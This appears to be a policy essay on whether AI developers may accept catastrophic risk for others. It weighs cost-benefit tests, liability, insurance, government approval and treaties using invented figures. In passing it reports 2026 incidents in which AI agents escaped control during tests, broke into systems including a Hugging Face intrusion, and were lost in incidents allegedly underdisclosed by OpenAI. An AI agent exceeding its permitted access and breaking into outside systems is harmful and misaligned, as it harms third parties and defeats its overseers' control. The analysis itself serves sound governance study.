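A developer could instead argue that a release does more good than harm, whether or not everyone agrees to it. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" is an argument of this kind, and the FRONTIER Act would make a similar comparison part of federal law. This approach is attractive because it includes the effects on everyone, including the patients who need the vaccine and the farmer who has never heard of the model.

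In the invented example, counting users' gains turns a $500 million loss into a $300 million gain. But there is a net gain only if the chance of disaster is below 0.13 percent, and the two estimates for the virology model fall on either side of that limit. A calculation this sensitive to the estimated chance of disaster deserves little confidence, especially if the company that wants to release the model supplied the numbers.

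The benefits are uncertain too. Suppose $400 million of the developer's $500 million comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor for something equally good. Society gains nothing from that switch, so the total benefit falls from $1.3 billion to $900 million, which is less than the expected harm. A developer that counts all its revenue as a benefit to society will overstate the case for almost any release.

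Even a correct total doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the developer and its customers get the whole $1.3 billion, and other people bear the expected $1 billion loss and get nothing, the release still passes the test. Economists often call such a change an improvement because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never actually pay them.

The method can also undercount harm to poor people. A calculation based on lost earnings would give the farmer's death a small fraction of the weight of a programmer's. Counting every life equally would fix this, but not the deeper problem that many small conveniences can outweigh a few deaths. Most societies accept such trade-offs for roads and medicines, where the losses are fairly predictable and the people at risk usually share in the gains, but the losses from a one-time catastrophe don't average out in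 that way.

Still, a developer shouldn't release a model that fails this test, since the release would harm the world even by the most permissive standard. But passing the test doesn't give the developer the right to accept the risk on behalf of the people the release leaves worse off.

### Making the developer pay

If those who benefit had to compensate those who are harmed, much of that objection would disappear. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would also have a reason to consider that harm before releasing a model.

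Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion seek to hold OpenAI responsible for such harm. A nonprofit law group called LASST sued in September, arguing that OpenAI was "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and asking for a court order against such practices (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under a California law signed in 2025, a company can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own.

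California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI in November, calling the company a public nuisance and seeking to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. Bonta expects such attacks to become larger and more frequent without outside pressure (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

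Bonta is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's unfair competition law. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by OpenAI's company and another by its nonprofit, the penalties would total $400,000, far less than OpenAI could lose if it had to give up profits.

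OpenAI can afford to pay for an intrusion like this one, but the developer in the example can pay for only 5 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a defendant that can't pay for all the harm it might do takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity, because it ignores any losses beyond what it can pay. The developer therefore treats the $1 trillion loss as a $50 billion one. It also has little reason to buy more insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

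A law could require insurance. Covering the whole $1 trillion would cost the developer at least $1 billion on average, twice what the release is worth to it. To go ahead, the developer would have to make the model safer or persuade users to pay more for it. In principle this is what society wants, because the requirement would stop a release worth $500 million but could still allow one worth $1.3 billion.

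But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had only about $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Shavell also found that compulsory insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't tell how careful the company is. An AI insurer would therefore have to test the safeguards itself, much as an independent auditor would. Requiring less insurance would still be useful because it would pay some victims and bring in an outsider with money at stake.

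In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil suggests collecting money before a catastrophe happens. When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked. In the example, $950 million of the expected loss falls on people the developer could never compensate. If the model had a 10 percent chance of causing a smaller incident that revealed the same danger, punitive damages of $9.5 billion for that incident would add the missing $950 million to the developer's expected liability. The developer has enough assets to pay those damages, so it would have a reason to buy the better classifier.

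This is the most promising version of the liability argument, but courts would find it hard to apply. A judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, using evidence that mostly comes from the defendant. If the smaller incident did $100 million in damage, the punitive award would be 95 times that amount, and the US Supreme Court has held that awards of ten times the damage or more will rarely be constitutional. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller incident first.

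A developer with enough money can pay to rebuild a company's servers, but it can't compensate the people killed in a pandemic. Liability gives the developer a good reason to be careful, but it is only weak support for the claim that the developer had the right to take the risk.

### Letting public institutions decide

If US officials could block a release, as several bills propose, they would have a better claim to speak for the public than a company does, because voters can replace the government they work for. Their claim would be stronger if the most dangerous releases also required their approval.

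AISI's test is a warning about the limits of public authority. The institute didn't stand to make money from the test and had more expertise in AI safety than most governments, but it still accepted a risk on behalf of GitHub's users and kept relying on its original judgment of that risk after the models had changed. Moving a decision from a company to a public body removes the profit motive, but the public body needs a fixed date or event that triggers a new review of the risk. AISI did publish its mistake within a week of finding it, as one would hope of a public institution.

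The larger objection is that people in other countries can't choose who accepts the risk for them. If a British agency's test harms a software maintainer in Brazil, the maintainer can't vote against the minister responsible. People outside the United States can't elect the members of Congress who would write an American approval law, and people outside the European Union have no say over the Commission. The general public doesn't elect the directors and trustees who oversee AI companies either. It can't replace OpenAI's nonprofit directors, for example, even though they must consider all of humanity when they make safety decisions.

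The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a pandemic killed the same share of people everywhere, about 96 percent of the deaths would be in other countries.

A government has an incentive problem too. Suppose Americans would get 60 percent of the $1.3 billion benefit from the model in the example but suffer only a quarter of the harm in a disaster. If the US government counted only the effects on its own citizens, it should approve the release as long as the chance of disaster is below about 0.31 percent. The limit for the world as a whole is 0.13 percent. The government's limit is much closer to the right one than the developer's 1 percent, but the government would still approve some releases that do more harm than good.

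Other governments can react after an incident, as the European Commission did when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. A poorer country with no AI regulator and few customers for these companies would have a harder time getting answers.

International law has dealt with similar problems. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a country liable for damage its space objects do on the ground in another country, even if it wasn't at fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars toward the cleanup, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million. A similar treaty for AI would give a government a reason to consider harm to foreigners when it approves a model, although no government could pay for a global pandemic.

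The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment, requires a country planning a project such as a nuclear plant to notify and consult the countries that the project could significantly harm. Those countries can't veto the project, but the government must take their comments into account when deciding whether to approve it. Governments could do the same with the few AI models that pose a risk across borders, for instance by sharing the test results and allowing 30 days for objections. Consulting every country about every model would be impractical, so an international body would probably have to comment on behalf of countries without their own experts.

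### When everyone adds a little

All four justifications become harder to apply when developers look only at marginal risk. Suppose five companies offer models that can answer the same dangerous virology questions, and together the models create a 0.5 percent annual chance of a serious attack. If any one company withdrew its model, most attackers would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 0.49 percent. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds 0.01 percentage points.

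The risks in the five reports add up to 0.05 points, a tenth of the real risk. No company considers the other 0.45 points in its decision, because each treats the other four models as a given. The first company to release such a model couldn't have made this argument at the time, but once the others follow, it can use their models to justify keeping its own on the market.

A single company that withdrew would lose its customers and make the public only slightly safer, so the companies aren't being dishonest. But the risk doesn't become acceptable just because no single company can do much about it.

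Consent doesn't solve this problem, because a person who agreed to five additions of 0.01 percentage points would not have agreed to a risk of 0.5 percent. Anthropic requires approval from its board and trust when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. This involves more people, but they too would be approving only the risk that one company adds.

Arguments that justify a release by its total benefits are often inconsistent. If attackers can easily switch to a competitor's model, so can vaccine researchers, so a company that counts only the risk its model adds should also count only the benefit it adds, which might be $80 million instead of $800 million. Comparing added risk with total benefit makes nearly every release look good.

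In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer because their mothers took a certain drug during pregnancy, but they couldn't prove which of its many manufacturers had made the doses their mothers took. California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. If a court divided the harm from an AI-assisted attack equally among the five developers, each would be liable for a fifth, and none could avoid liability by blaming the other four. But if each developer had $50 billion, together they could pay only a quarter of a $1 trillion loss.

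The 2026 tests show how small risks can add up within a single company. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anyone approving a single run could reasonably have ignored a risk that small. AISI notes that allowing internet access and turning off safeguards had been common practice in the field, so each tester could also say it was doing what others did. Somebody needed to ask how many outsiders the whole testing program was likely to harm.

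The same approach would work for releases. A regulator could limit the total risk of all five models, measured against a world without any of them. OpenAI uses a similar method when it measures some biological risks against the tools of 2021. If the limit were 0.25 percent a year, the companies would have to halve that total risk.

A national regulator can limit the risk only from the models it controls. An American official might approve a dangerous model because a Chinese one is equally capable, and a Chinese official might approve that one because of the American model. Each official would have accepted a small added risk for their own country, but a farmer in Malawi would face the combined risk from both models. To limit that combined risk, the two governments would have to agree on a limit and let each other check the results.
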